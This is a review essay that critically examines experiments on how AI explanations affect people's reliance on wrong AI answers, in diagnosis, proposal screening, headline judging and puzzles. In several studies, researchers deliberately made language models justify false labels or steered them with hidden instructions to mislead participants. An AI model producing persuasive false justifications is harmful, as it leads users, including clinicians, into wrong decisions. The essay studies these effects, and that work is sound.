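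In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The researchers built some of the AI models to be systematically biased, for example to predict pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over. Predictions from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when shown with heat maps on the chest X-rays. The heat maps should have exposed the bias, because they sometimes highlighted areas unrelated to the disease. They may have helped a little, but the difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance. So a wrong AI answer can mislead trained clinicians, at least in a task they usually do well.

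Xu and colleagues have better evidence that experience matters. They gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 13.0. The label fits the task poorly, because a physician who rejected every wrong answer but couldn't name the right disease would still count as deferential. Since this problem affects both groups, the comparison between them is more reliable than either group's share.

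The label has another weakness in the lay experiment, because people who are worse at the task will more often get both of the AI's wrong photographs wrong even if they ignore the AI. Deferential lay people had been right about 65.8% of the photographs without the AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. At 65.8% accuracy, about 12 people in 100 would get both photographs wrong without the AI's influence, and at 72.5% about 8 would, if those photographs were no harder than the rest. According to Zewe, the researchers take the difference in accuracy to mean that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but some difference would appear even if nobody deferred to the AI.

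Physicians improved most on average with the bare prediction and least with the written explanation, the reverse of the lay result. Their gain was 8.1 points smaller with the written explanation than with the bare prediction, but the plausible range runs from 20.7 points smaller to 4.4 points larger. Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best" with no explanation, which is true of this sample but may not hold in another. The written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, including when the AI was wrong. If that result holds up, the same kind of text that made lay people worse at judging their own decisions helped physicians judge theirs.

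### Seeing the AI's answer first

About half of the participants in both experiments judged each case alone before they saw the AI's output. The rest saw the output first, then reconsidered the case with the output hidden. According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the AI was wrong, but the tests in the main text support this less strongly. By the second round, when everyone had seen the same information, the order made no detectable difference to overall accuracy. The estimated differences were half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and both could easily be due to chance.

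The evidence for an effect again comes from the share of participants classed as deferential. Among lay people, that share was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the version with written explanations. But the 153 physicians were split across four versions and two orders, with about 19 in each group, so 19 points is about four people.

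The claim is still plausible. People who have already committed to a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's reasons, while people who haven't may use those reasons to form their first impression. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment is consistent with this, since people who made their own prediction first followed the AI at closer to the best possible rate.

### Screening proposals for a competition

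Many of the decisions that organisations now hand partly to language models can't be checked by a later test, as medical decisions often can. An experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for technology projects with a social purpose, shows how explanations work in such decisions. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early version of the study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes how 228 people screened 48 real proposals from a 2024 competition on health equity. The screeners made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should advance to the next round.

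The language model GPT-4 assessed each proposal on five criteria. Screeners saw either no recommendation, only a "pass" or "fail" on each criterion, or the same results with a written rationale. Each person worked under two of these three conditions, in random order. The table shows how often the screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's, including decisions they made without seeing its recommendation.

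| GPT-4's recommendation | Screeners saw no recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |

As with the moles, most of the increase in agreement came from the AI's answer rather than its explanation. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal, the recommendation alone raised agreement by about 22 points, and the rationale added about 5 more. When it recommended passing a proposal, the rationale added nothing.

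The additional effect of the rationale depended on the reason for rejecting the proposal. The rationale made no difference on factual criteria, such as whether the team had at least built a prototype. On matters of opinion, such as whether the proposal was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time, screeners followed GPT-4's recommendation to reject 12 points more often if they saw a rationale. A confident paragraph has more influence on these judgments because screeners can't look them up the way they can look up whether a prototype exists.

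These figures show how often people followed the AI, and GPT-4 was presumably right about some of the rejections. Later versions of the study compare the decisions with those of an expert panel, but their conclusions differ slightly. According to the abstract of *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), screeners made better decisions with either form of AI help than with none, and rationales brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales didn't. A small gain that was statistically significant in one analysis but not the other could explain the difference. In both versions, rationales made people follow the AI more but didn't lead to better decisions than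 bare recommendations did.

According to Wright, the newer version also finds that rationales substantially increased "false negatives", proposals that the screeners rejected but the expert panel would have let through. It attributes this to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a screener correctly goes against the AI.

Several features of the experiment probably made this more likely. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal, and the rationales ran to about 200 words per criterion. Reading five of them would have used up the time before the screener opened the proposal. Screeners took about as long with rationales as without, so the time they spent reading GPT-4's text left less time for checking it. Text of any kind would have had this effect, though the researchers may be right to blame persuasive text for replacing independent verification.

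GPT-4 also recommended many rejections by design. It gave each proposal a percentage for each criterion, and the researchers set the pass mark at 75% because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions. Lane and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is somewhat arbitrary. At that mark, GPT-4 rejected 28 of the 48 proposals. A lower mark would have led to fewer wrong rejections, and so to fewer rationales supporting them.

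The result also differs from the medical one in that the rationales affected experts and non-experts alike. But 156 of the 228 screeners were students or recent graduates, so Wright's description of the group as "experienced evaluators" is misleading. The other 72 counted as experts because they worked for MIT Solve or had a connection to it as judges or affiliates. They knew how the competition worked, but many may have known no more than the students about, say, diagnostic equipment for rural clinics. So we can't tell from the experiment whether a specialist in the subject of a proposal would have resisted the rationale.

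Screeners who clicked around the interface more when GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially if they saw a rationale. This could mean that looking closely helped them spot bad reasons, or that people who already disagreed went looking for support. A count of mouse clicks can't distinguish the two.

De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, recommend withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas, because the rationales reduce independent checking. On this evidence, that seems reasonable for a two-minute first screening. But it would be a mistake to apply it to every decision without a clear right answer, since someone with half a day to assess a proposal has far more time to check the rationale.

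### Reasons written to defend a falsehood

Danry and colleagues tested what happens when a language model is deliberately used to justify falsehoods, whereas the errors made by Xu's AI and Lane's GPT-4 were accidental. In Danry's experiment, 589 people judged news headlines, and an AI told them whether each was true or false. Some of these labels were deliberately wrong. Some labels came with an explanation written by the model, which justified the label even when it was wrong.

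A wrong label with an explanation raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, more than a wrong label alone. The mole experiment made the same comparison with medical images and got the same result. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably less misled. Explanations persuaded less when their reasons didn't logically support the label, so readers weren't simply reacting to the presence of text.

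Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones. This could happen even if both kinds were equally persuasive. Many people already lean towards the truth about a headline, so an honest explanation often has much less room to change their beliefs than a deceptive one.

The underlying result predates chat assistants and comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021). Besides using the law-school questions described earlier, the study had people judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and brought no overall improvement over showing only the answer and the AI's confidence. Many researchers had expected explanations to help people and AI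 together outperform either alone, so the study became a standard reference for the opposite view.

### Which effects recur

The most consistent finding is that wrong answers greatly reduce people's accuracy even without an explanation. The prediction alone lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 points in the mole experiment, and biased predictions lowered that of Jabbour's clinicians by 11.3. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report a similar drop with a chat assistant. They gave people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and used hidden instructions to make the assistant right on some and wrong on others. In their first experiment, access to the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender". They didn't vary whether the assistant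 gave reasons, so their result can't show how much of the drop came from explanations, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of such a drop to them.

Written explanations increased the harm from wrong AI answers in tasks as different as judging moles and judging headlines, and they also increased compliance in the proposal screening. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The 6.5 points from the mole experiment and the 5 points from the screening aren't directly comparable, because the screening figure includes correct recommendations. Heat maps had no clear effect in either medical experiment, which suggests that "explanations" is too broad a category for a general claim about harm.

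The evidence that physicians resist wrong answers comes from one task in which their accuracy was already low, and Jabbour's clinicians didn't show the same resistance. The evidence for an effect of seeing the AI's answer first comes mainly from small groups and a rough category. The extra rejections of promising proposals occurred in a single competition with a strict pass mark and a short timer. Any of these findings may prove to be general, but the evidence is still too limited to guide the design of a hospital system.

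Artificial error rates give researchers enough wrong answers to analyse, but they also make the total harm look larger than it would be with a good tool. Jabbour's biased models, Danry's false labels and Shaw and Nave's hidden instructions all produced errors on purpose, and Schemmer's hotel-review AI was wrong about half of the reviews that people saw. If the AI in the mole experiment were wrong in 5% of cases instead of 17%, and people behaved the same way, the written explanations would cause about 3 extra wrong decisions per 1,000 photographs instead of 11.

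However, people might behave differently when errors are rare. Someone who has used a tool for a year and can't remember it being wrong has much less reason to check its next answer than someone who has seen an AI make several obvious mistakes in half an hour. The long-time user may therefore accept a larger share of the tool's errors than any of these participants did. A short experiment with many errors could overstate how many wrong decisions explanations cause, while understating how often people accept a wrong answer when they get one.

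## What makes an explanation help or hurt error detection

Written explanations led people to accept more wrong answers about moles and news headlines, but in other experiments explanations helped people reject wrong answers. Much of the difference depends on what a user has to do to find an error and whether the explanation makes that easier.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. They can do the task themselves, check the explanation, or accept the answer without any effort. On this account, explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking much easier than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. Someone estimating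 the calories in a photographed meal gains little from an AI that lists a figure for each ingredient, because she would have to estimate those figures too.

The researchers tested the idea with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

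In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Checking whether a line crosses a wall is much faster than solving a maze that large. The second experiment replaced the line with written directions for the same route, such as "left, left, up, right". Readers had to trace the route themselves, and they accepted about as many wrong exits as people who saw no explanation.

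A third experiment made the errors more obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted any of the three wrong exits suggested to them. With so small a sample, a true over-reliance rate of a few per cent could easily have given the same result. In a fourth experiment, raising the bonus for each solved maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, as the theory predicts.

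The maze is an unusually favourable case because a route that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, and few explanations prove anything. The reasons given to Anna's doctor were quick to check and true, although the answer was wrong. A quick check helps only if it would give a different result when the answer is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues guaranteed this by giving every wrong answer a visibly faulty route. A language model defending a wrong diagnosis may well produce reasons with no visible fault. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few methods for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

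### When users can't tell which answer is right

A later experiment seems to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against that suggestion.

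The researchers chose 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. They measured the difficulty of each by how much people disagreed about it without the AI:

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. With five options, *a* can't be lower than 0.2, so *d* runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when answers are split evenly across the options, as if people were guessing. If 84% choose the same profession, *d* is 0.2, and if 60% do, it is 0.5.

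On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's wrong answer less often than people who didn't. The gap closed as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with highlights agreed slightly more often. This trend was only just statistically significant (p = .039). The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between biographies, and with only 14 biographies, one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the trend.

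As Zhang and colleagues point out, the two experiments measured different kinds of difficulty. A large maze takes effort to solve, but anybody can confirm the one right answer. A hard biography takes no more effort to read than an easy one, but two professions both seem plausible. Highlighting the word "patients", for example, doesn't help a reader who can't decide between physician and surgeon. Zhang and colleagues consider medical images closer to the biographies, since an ambiguous scan is no more complex than a clear one. If so, drawing attention to part of a scan will help least when the scan is ambiguous, which is when doctors most want help.

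In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) tested predictions that users could hardly judge. Their 162 participants had to predict, for instance, whether it would rain the next day or whether a person had a high risk of stroke. The "AI" answers were random, and the researchers picked cases so that half of the answers were right. Some participants also saw explanations. One explanation given for a prediction of low stroke risk was that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk.

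When a participant and the system disagreed, the odds that the participant switched were about twice as high with an explanation. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.04 to 4.56 times, and it includes switches to both right and wrong answers, so it isn't an over-reliance rate. Participants' uncertainty made a much bigger difference. Those with no confidence in their first answer switched in roughly 71% of cases without an explanation and 87% with one, compared with 10% and 14% for confident participants.

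Switching was understandable, because the figures about similar people came from real data. The explanations misled people by showing the percentage of similar cases that matched the random prediction only when it was at least 60%. Otherwise, the program listed features of the case and stated that the prediction would have been different if those features had had different values. Seeing that only 40% of similar cases matched would have given a participant a good reason to reject the prediction. The skin tool that retrieved only photographs with its own diagnosis had the same fault.

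### The format of the explanation

The most encouraging medical result comes from a radiology study, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). It gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each (2,020 assessments). Each case included a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The first format was slightly more than a bare answer, averaging 63 words compared with 189 for the step-by-step version.

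Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short output. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format, however, because asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of 20 cases (80%) when it reasoned step by step and 15 (75%) when it gave the short output. If every radiologist got the one extra case right with good advice and wrong with bad advice, it would account for 5 of the 7.2 points. The true contribution was probably smaller, since radiologists didn't always follow GPT-4.

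Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this in two ways. First, they used a statistical model to adjust for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the step-by-step format still had an advantage. Second, they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short output, but the difference was not significant. This comparison used fewer cases, so it doesn't rule out a benefit.

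The figures for wrong diagnoses are harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. Radiologists followed 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning. With the short output, they followed 25.0% when the accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it wasn't. If the longer reasoning had exposed errors, they should have followed fewer. The step-by-step format may have improved GPT-4's advice or made radiologists more willing to accept a correct diagnosis, but these figures don't suggest that it helped them catch more wrong ones than the short output did.

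The ranked list did much worse. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still followed it in 63.3% of cases if the explanation was correct and 80.0% if it wasn't. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. This can't fully explain the result, because in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. GPT-4 also made more errors in this format, and some of the extra errors may have been especially convincing.

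Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared formats on two tasks: choosing the missing piece of a visual pattern from eight options, and answering logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Each version of the AI had 20 users. They answered ten questions, and the AI was wrong on four of those. Users "caught" a wrong answer if they rejected it and chose the right one.

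| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions | Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
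| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people caught 13 of 80 wrong answers with explanations and 30 of 80 with probabilities, but the differences across the AI versions were not statistically significant (p = .055). Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, and a network built for such puzzles supplied the probabilities, so the two groups weren't necessarily judging the same errors.

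On the logic questions, language-model explanations did best on both error-catching and overall accuracy. The paper prints identical test statistics for the two measures, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The evidence on error-catching is still fairly convincing, because people caught 38 of 80 errors with explanations and 22 of 80 without, a difference of 20 percentage points with a rough margin of error of 15 points either way. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations hurt people on the same kind of question when the AI was wrong, and the expert-written explanations in Cohen's experiment came from that earlier study.

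Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit verbal problems. A reader can compare each step of the argument with the wording of the question. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences back into shapes, much as people in the maze experiment had to turn "left, left, up" back into a route. How much the probabilities helped may also have depended on the model. The puzzle network often spread its probabilities over several options, which could alert users to a doubtful answer. ChatGPT-5, which answered the logic questions, often assigned a very high probability to its wrong answers, and that could only reassure users. The tasks differed in too many ways for the experiments to show which of these accounts is right.

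### Whether people read the explanation

All of this assumes that users read what is on the screen, but *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that they often don't. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. One of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the option that was clearly wrong. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% didn't follow the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's output.

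The 87% probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in their easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so people had little reason to read on. Across the experiment, participants spent about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with them as when it didn't.

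That habit saves time, but it means people barely look at the explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake. If they read it, an obvious flaw in the explanation might lead them to correct the mistake.

Designers can force people to engage, for instance by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people accept fewer of the AI's correct answers. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for anyone selling the software.

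### Evidence, sources and counter-arguments

A system can show the material behind an answer instead of explaining the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Everyone could open two documents that the AI had used. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. All three groups rated the documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right. People with explanations used the documents less, though they went back to them when an explanation seemed thin or flawed.

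This shows that people want evidence, but not that evidence helps them catch errors. Every group had the documents, so there was no comparison group without them. The experiment also asked people whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, not whether the claim was true. Warren and colleagues chose that question because people in a pilot study often read the documents and ignored the AI. A thesis that seems to report the same experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds that the explanations had no detectable effect on confidence, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in all three groups.

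Links to sources have a better record. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examines explanations, sources and inconsistencies in answers from language models. In what appears to be the same experiment, described by Warren and colleagues, people over-relied less when answers listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing a reputable name, not from reading the page. The researchers had checked that the sources were accurate, but people could place the same trust in a false claim if a model attached a reputable link to it.

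Inconsistencies may also help readers detect errors, because a reader who sees an explanation contradict itself can tell that something is wrong without knowing the answer. Looking for contradictions is one of the easiest checks available, but it only catches errors that produce a contradiction. Removing contradictions from a model's explanations without improving its answers could therefore make its errors harder to spot.

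Splitting the advice into parts might also expose a weak point, but *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tried this and found no sign that explanations improved error detection. Another approach is to present arguments against each option as well as for it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people who reported illegal social-media posts and had to choose which provision of German criminal law each post violated. One AI assistant highlighted a single provision and gave a short rationale. Another gave arguments for and against several provisions and highlighted none. When the AI's output contained errors, people chose the right provision more often with the second assistant, and their mistakes were legally closer to the right answer. People were faster with the first assistant when it was right, but it didn't improve the reasons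 they wrote in their reports compared with having no AI, and sometimes made them worse.

Unlike the first assistant, the second added counter-arguments and withheld a recommendation. People may have avoided the AI's errors mainly because it had no highlighted answer to accept. The radiology experiment also suggests this. Its ranked list included alternatives and reasons against them, but it put one diagnosis at the top, and radiologists followed that diagnosis even when it was wrong. Testing a version with both counter-arguments and a highlighted provision would separate the effect of the counter-arguments from the effect of withholding a recommendation.

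### What to record with each decision

A hospital's over-reliance rate can change for reasons unrelated to explanations. Suppose its doctors accept 20% of the AI's wrong answers on easy cases and 60% on hard ones. If half of the AI's errors fall on hard cases, the over-reliance rate is 40%. If three-quarters do, the rate is 50%, even though the doctors' behaviour hasn't changed. A monitoring team can recognise such shifts only if it logs the conditions of each decision, including the user's expertise, the difficulty of the case, the format of the explanation, the order of display and the time spent.

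A user's record on similar cases without the AI is a much better measure of expertise than a job title. In the MIT Solve screening, for example, people could count as experts without knowing the technology in the proposals.

Difficulty needs two entries, one for effort and one for uncertainty. The team can estimate effort from how long similar cases take without the AI. To estimate uncertainty, it could ask several colleagues to judge a sample of cases alone and use Zhang's formula to score their disagreement. A low score doesn't mean the colleagues are right, since the formula rates a case as easy even if everyone picks the same wrong answer. The model's own confidence is a worse measure, because ChatGPT-5 made confident errors on the logic questions.

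The format entry should contain the output exactly as the user saw it, including any highlighted answer, probability or source, and identify the model and instructions that produced it. Without this information, a team that switched from short to step-by-step explanations could credit the format with an improvement that came from better diagnoses, as could have happened in the radiology experiment.

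Order of display covers whether the user made a first judgement before seeing the AI's answer, and whether the explanation appeared at once or only after a click. The evidence on the best order is mixed. People in the re-arrest experiment relied on the AI more sensibly when they made their own prediction first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions made doctors more accurate if shown before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if shown afterwards. A team that doesn't record the order can't tell which works better for its users.

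The team should start timing when the AI's output appears, and separately record the time before it and any evidence the user opened. Long times are hard to interpret. In Spillner's experiment, people who decided within two seconds of seeing the AI's output were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because people linger over hard cases. Very short times are more informative. Nobody reads a 189-word explanation in two seconds, so if a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis that quickly, the explanation's reasoning probably didn't persuade her.

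## Wrong explanations attached to correct answers

In all the rates described so far, a right decision counts as a success. But a user can decide correctly for a false reason and make mistakes later because of it. Suppose a skin tool correctly answers "melanoma" and explains that "the mole is symmetrical, which is typical of melanoma". The mole is symmetrical, but symmetry usually suggests that a mole is harmless. A trainee doctor who believes the explanation orders a biopsy, which confirms the answer and, to her, seems to confirm the reason too. Months later, in a clinic without the tool, she might send home a patient with an asymmetrical melanoma. The good result may also make her less inclined to check the tool's next explanation. The hospital would record her first decision as correct and would not link the later mistake to the tool.

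*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes similar errors in feedback that a language model wrote on a German mock exam in statistics. In eight cases, the model treated an ordinal variable (one with ordered values, such as school grades) as a nominal one (with unordered values, such as eye colour). The paper warns that convincing but wrong explanations can "silently" give students false concepts. The risk is plausible, but errors in the feedback don't show that students learned false concepts from it.

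Wrong explanations of correct answers may be common even when a tool is accurate. *CANDY* (2025), a test of language models on Chinese misinformation, associates flawed explanations with 91.2% of wrong conclusions and 8.8% of right ones. These percentages may be the rates of flawed explanations in each group, but they add up to 100, so they may instead show how flawed explanations split between the two groups. If they are rates, a tool that was right in 950 of 1,000 cases would give flawed explanations for about 84 right answers and 46 wrong ones.

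### What people learn from a wrong explanation

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested whether wrong explanations still do harm after the AI's help ends. Their 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian, three styles that are hard to tell apart. They first read a description of each style and classified six buildings alone. Then, in four groups of 40, they classified 12 more with no AI, with only the AI's answer, with the answer and a right explanation, or with the answer and a wrong explanation. Finally, everyone classified six new buildings alone and described the three styles in their own words.

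GPT-4o wrote the explanations, each at most three sentences long. The AI's answers were always right, but the wrong explanations justified them with features of the other styles. Those features were visible in the photograph, so participants couldn't spot the error just by looking at the building. They had to know the styles or reopen the descriptions, which they could do at any time during the main task.

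The table shows the percentage of buildings each group classified correctly and the average score for the written descriptions. The "before" figures follow from the gains the paper reports.

| Group | Before | With support | After | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| Answer only | 51.6 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Right explanation | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
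| Wrong explanation | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

Because the AI was always right, every mistake people made with its help was under-reliance, meaning they rejected a right answer. The under-reliance rate was 14.0% with wrong explanations, 7.5% with right ones and 12.1% with the answer alone. The difference between wrong and right explanations was statistically significant, but the difference between wrong explanations and none was not, so it isn't clear that people would have done better with no explanation than with a wrong one.

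The evidence of later harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract states that wrong explanations impaired "procedural knowledge", the ability to do the task alone. On the last six buildings, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower than people who had seen right ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .085). The plausible range runs from about 20 points lower to 1 point higher. Most of the gap existed before anyone saw an explanation, since the group with right explanations started 6.7 points ahead. That group then improved by 13.7 points, nearly the same as the other group's 11.2. The paper's results section does state that the data don't support the hypothesis.

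Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues also point to the fall in accuracy when the AI's help ended. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points after wrong explanations, 22.5 after answers alone and 20.0 after right explanations. The first two figures are practically identical, and most of the fall probably reflects the loss of an AI whose answers were always right.

The written descriptions of what distinguishes the styles provide better evidence. A language model scored them, and people who had seen wrong explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only answers (p = .046), though the two groups classified buildings about equally well. We'd expect this pattern if people had picked up false reasons from the explanations. However, the group that saw wrong explanations didn't score significantly lower than people who had seen right explanations or had no AI.

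The researchers call the harm a "misinformation effect", after 1970s experiments by Loftus and colleagues in which false information distorted people's memories of an event. Based on these results, the effect on people's reasons is likely but uncertain, and the effect on their later decisions is unproven.

### When a bad reason discredits a good answer

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, looked only at immediate errors. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated version of ChatGPT. The simulation answered 13 puzzles correctly but gave misleading explanations for six of those answers. In one puzzle, students had to find the word that didn't belong. The AI correctly chose "flowers", but its explanation was that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

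Students solved fewer puzzles when a right answer came with a misleading explanation than when it came with a good one (p < .001). If we picked one accuracy score at random from each condition, the score from the condition with good explanations would be higher about 79% of the time. The two conditions used different puzzles, but the researchers report that the ones with misleading explanations were easier.

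The paper calls this the "XAI halo effect". In psychology, a halo effect is when someone's impression of one quality affects their judgement of another. Here, a poor explanation makes the user distrust a good answer. But the paper also suggests that students were so satisfied with the explanations that they didn't verify the answers. These two accounts conflict. A student who believes a misleading explanation and accepts the right answer without checking it still solves the puzzle. To get it wrong, she has to choose a different option, either because she distrusts the AI or because the false reason confuses her. The experiment recorded students' answers and confidence but not whether they checked the AI's answers, so the claim about verification is a guess.

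Cabitza and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between the two conditions (p = .086) and inferred that students didn't notice the bad explanations. With only 22 students, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in confidence. The order of the puzzles may also have affected the results. The researchers put nine right answers first to build trust, so all six wrong answers were among the last ten puzzles. If many of the misleading explanations for right answers also came late, students may have rejected those answers because the AI had started making mistakes.

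The students who did worst overall were also the most affected by misleading explanations, but this compares only the top and bottom quarters of the class, five or six people each. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of bird identification, suggests a similar pattern. It used a short test to divide 136 participants into experts and non-experts. Participants identified each bird on their own, then saw the AI's answer and explanation and could change their answer. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), accuracy fell when explanations were incorrect, particularly among non-experts. One of the AI's explanations gave the Cerulean Warbler a grey head, which that species doesn't have. An expert could ignore the mistake and still accept the correct name, but a beginner might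 reject the name, or accept it and look for a grey head when identifying the species in future.

### Four combinations of answer and explanation

Morrison and colleagues showed every participant three birds for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong explanation. The table below lists the expected effect of each combination on decisions made now with the AI and later without it. In the table, an explanation counts as right if the case has the features it names and those features support the answer.

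| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | **Now:** fewest errors. **Later:** users have learned a sound reason. | **Now:** some users reject the right answer. **Later:** users who accepted the reason may misjudge other cases. |
| **Wrong answer** | **Now:** users may accept the answer because the reason survives a check. **Later:** they may give a real sign too much weight. | **Now:** users who spot the false reason can reject the answer. **Later:** users who don't may repeat both errors. |

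Anna's case, with a sound reason for a wrong answer, belongs in the bottom left, and the trainee's belongs in the top right. A log that records only whether the answer was right merges the two columns, so the trainee's decision would look like a complete success.

In the two cells on the right, noticing a bad explanation helps users when the answer is wrong and hurts them when it is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that participants trusted answers less when they found the explanation unhelpful, and that this benefited them because most of those answers were wrong. In the logic puzzles, the same reaction led people to give up right answers. Whether users should reject an answer because of a bad explanation therefore depends on how often the tool gives bad explanations for right answers. In the earlier calculation, 84 flawed explanations came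 with right answers and 46 with wrong ones, so a user who rejected every answer with a flawed explanation would lose 84 right answers and avoid 46 wrong ones.

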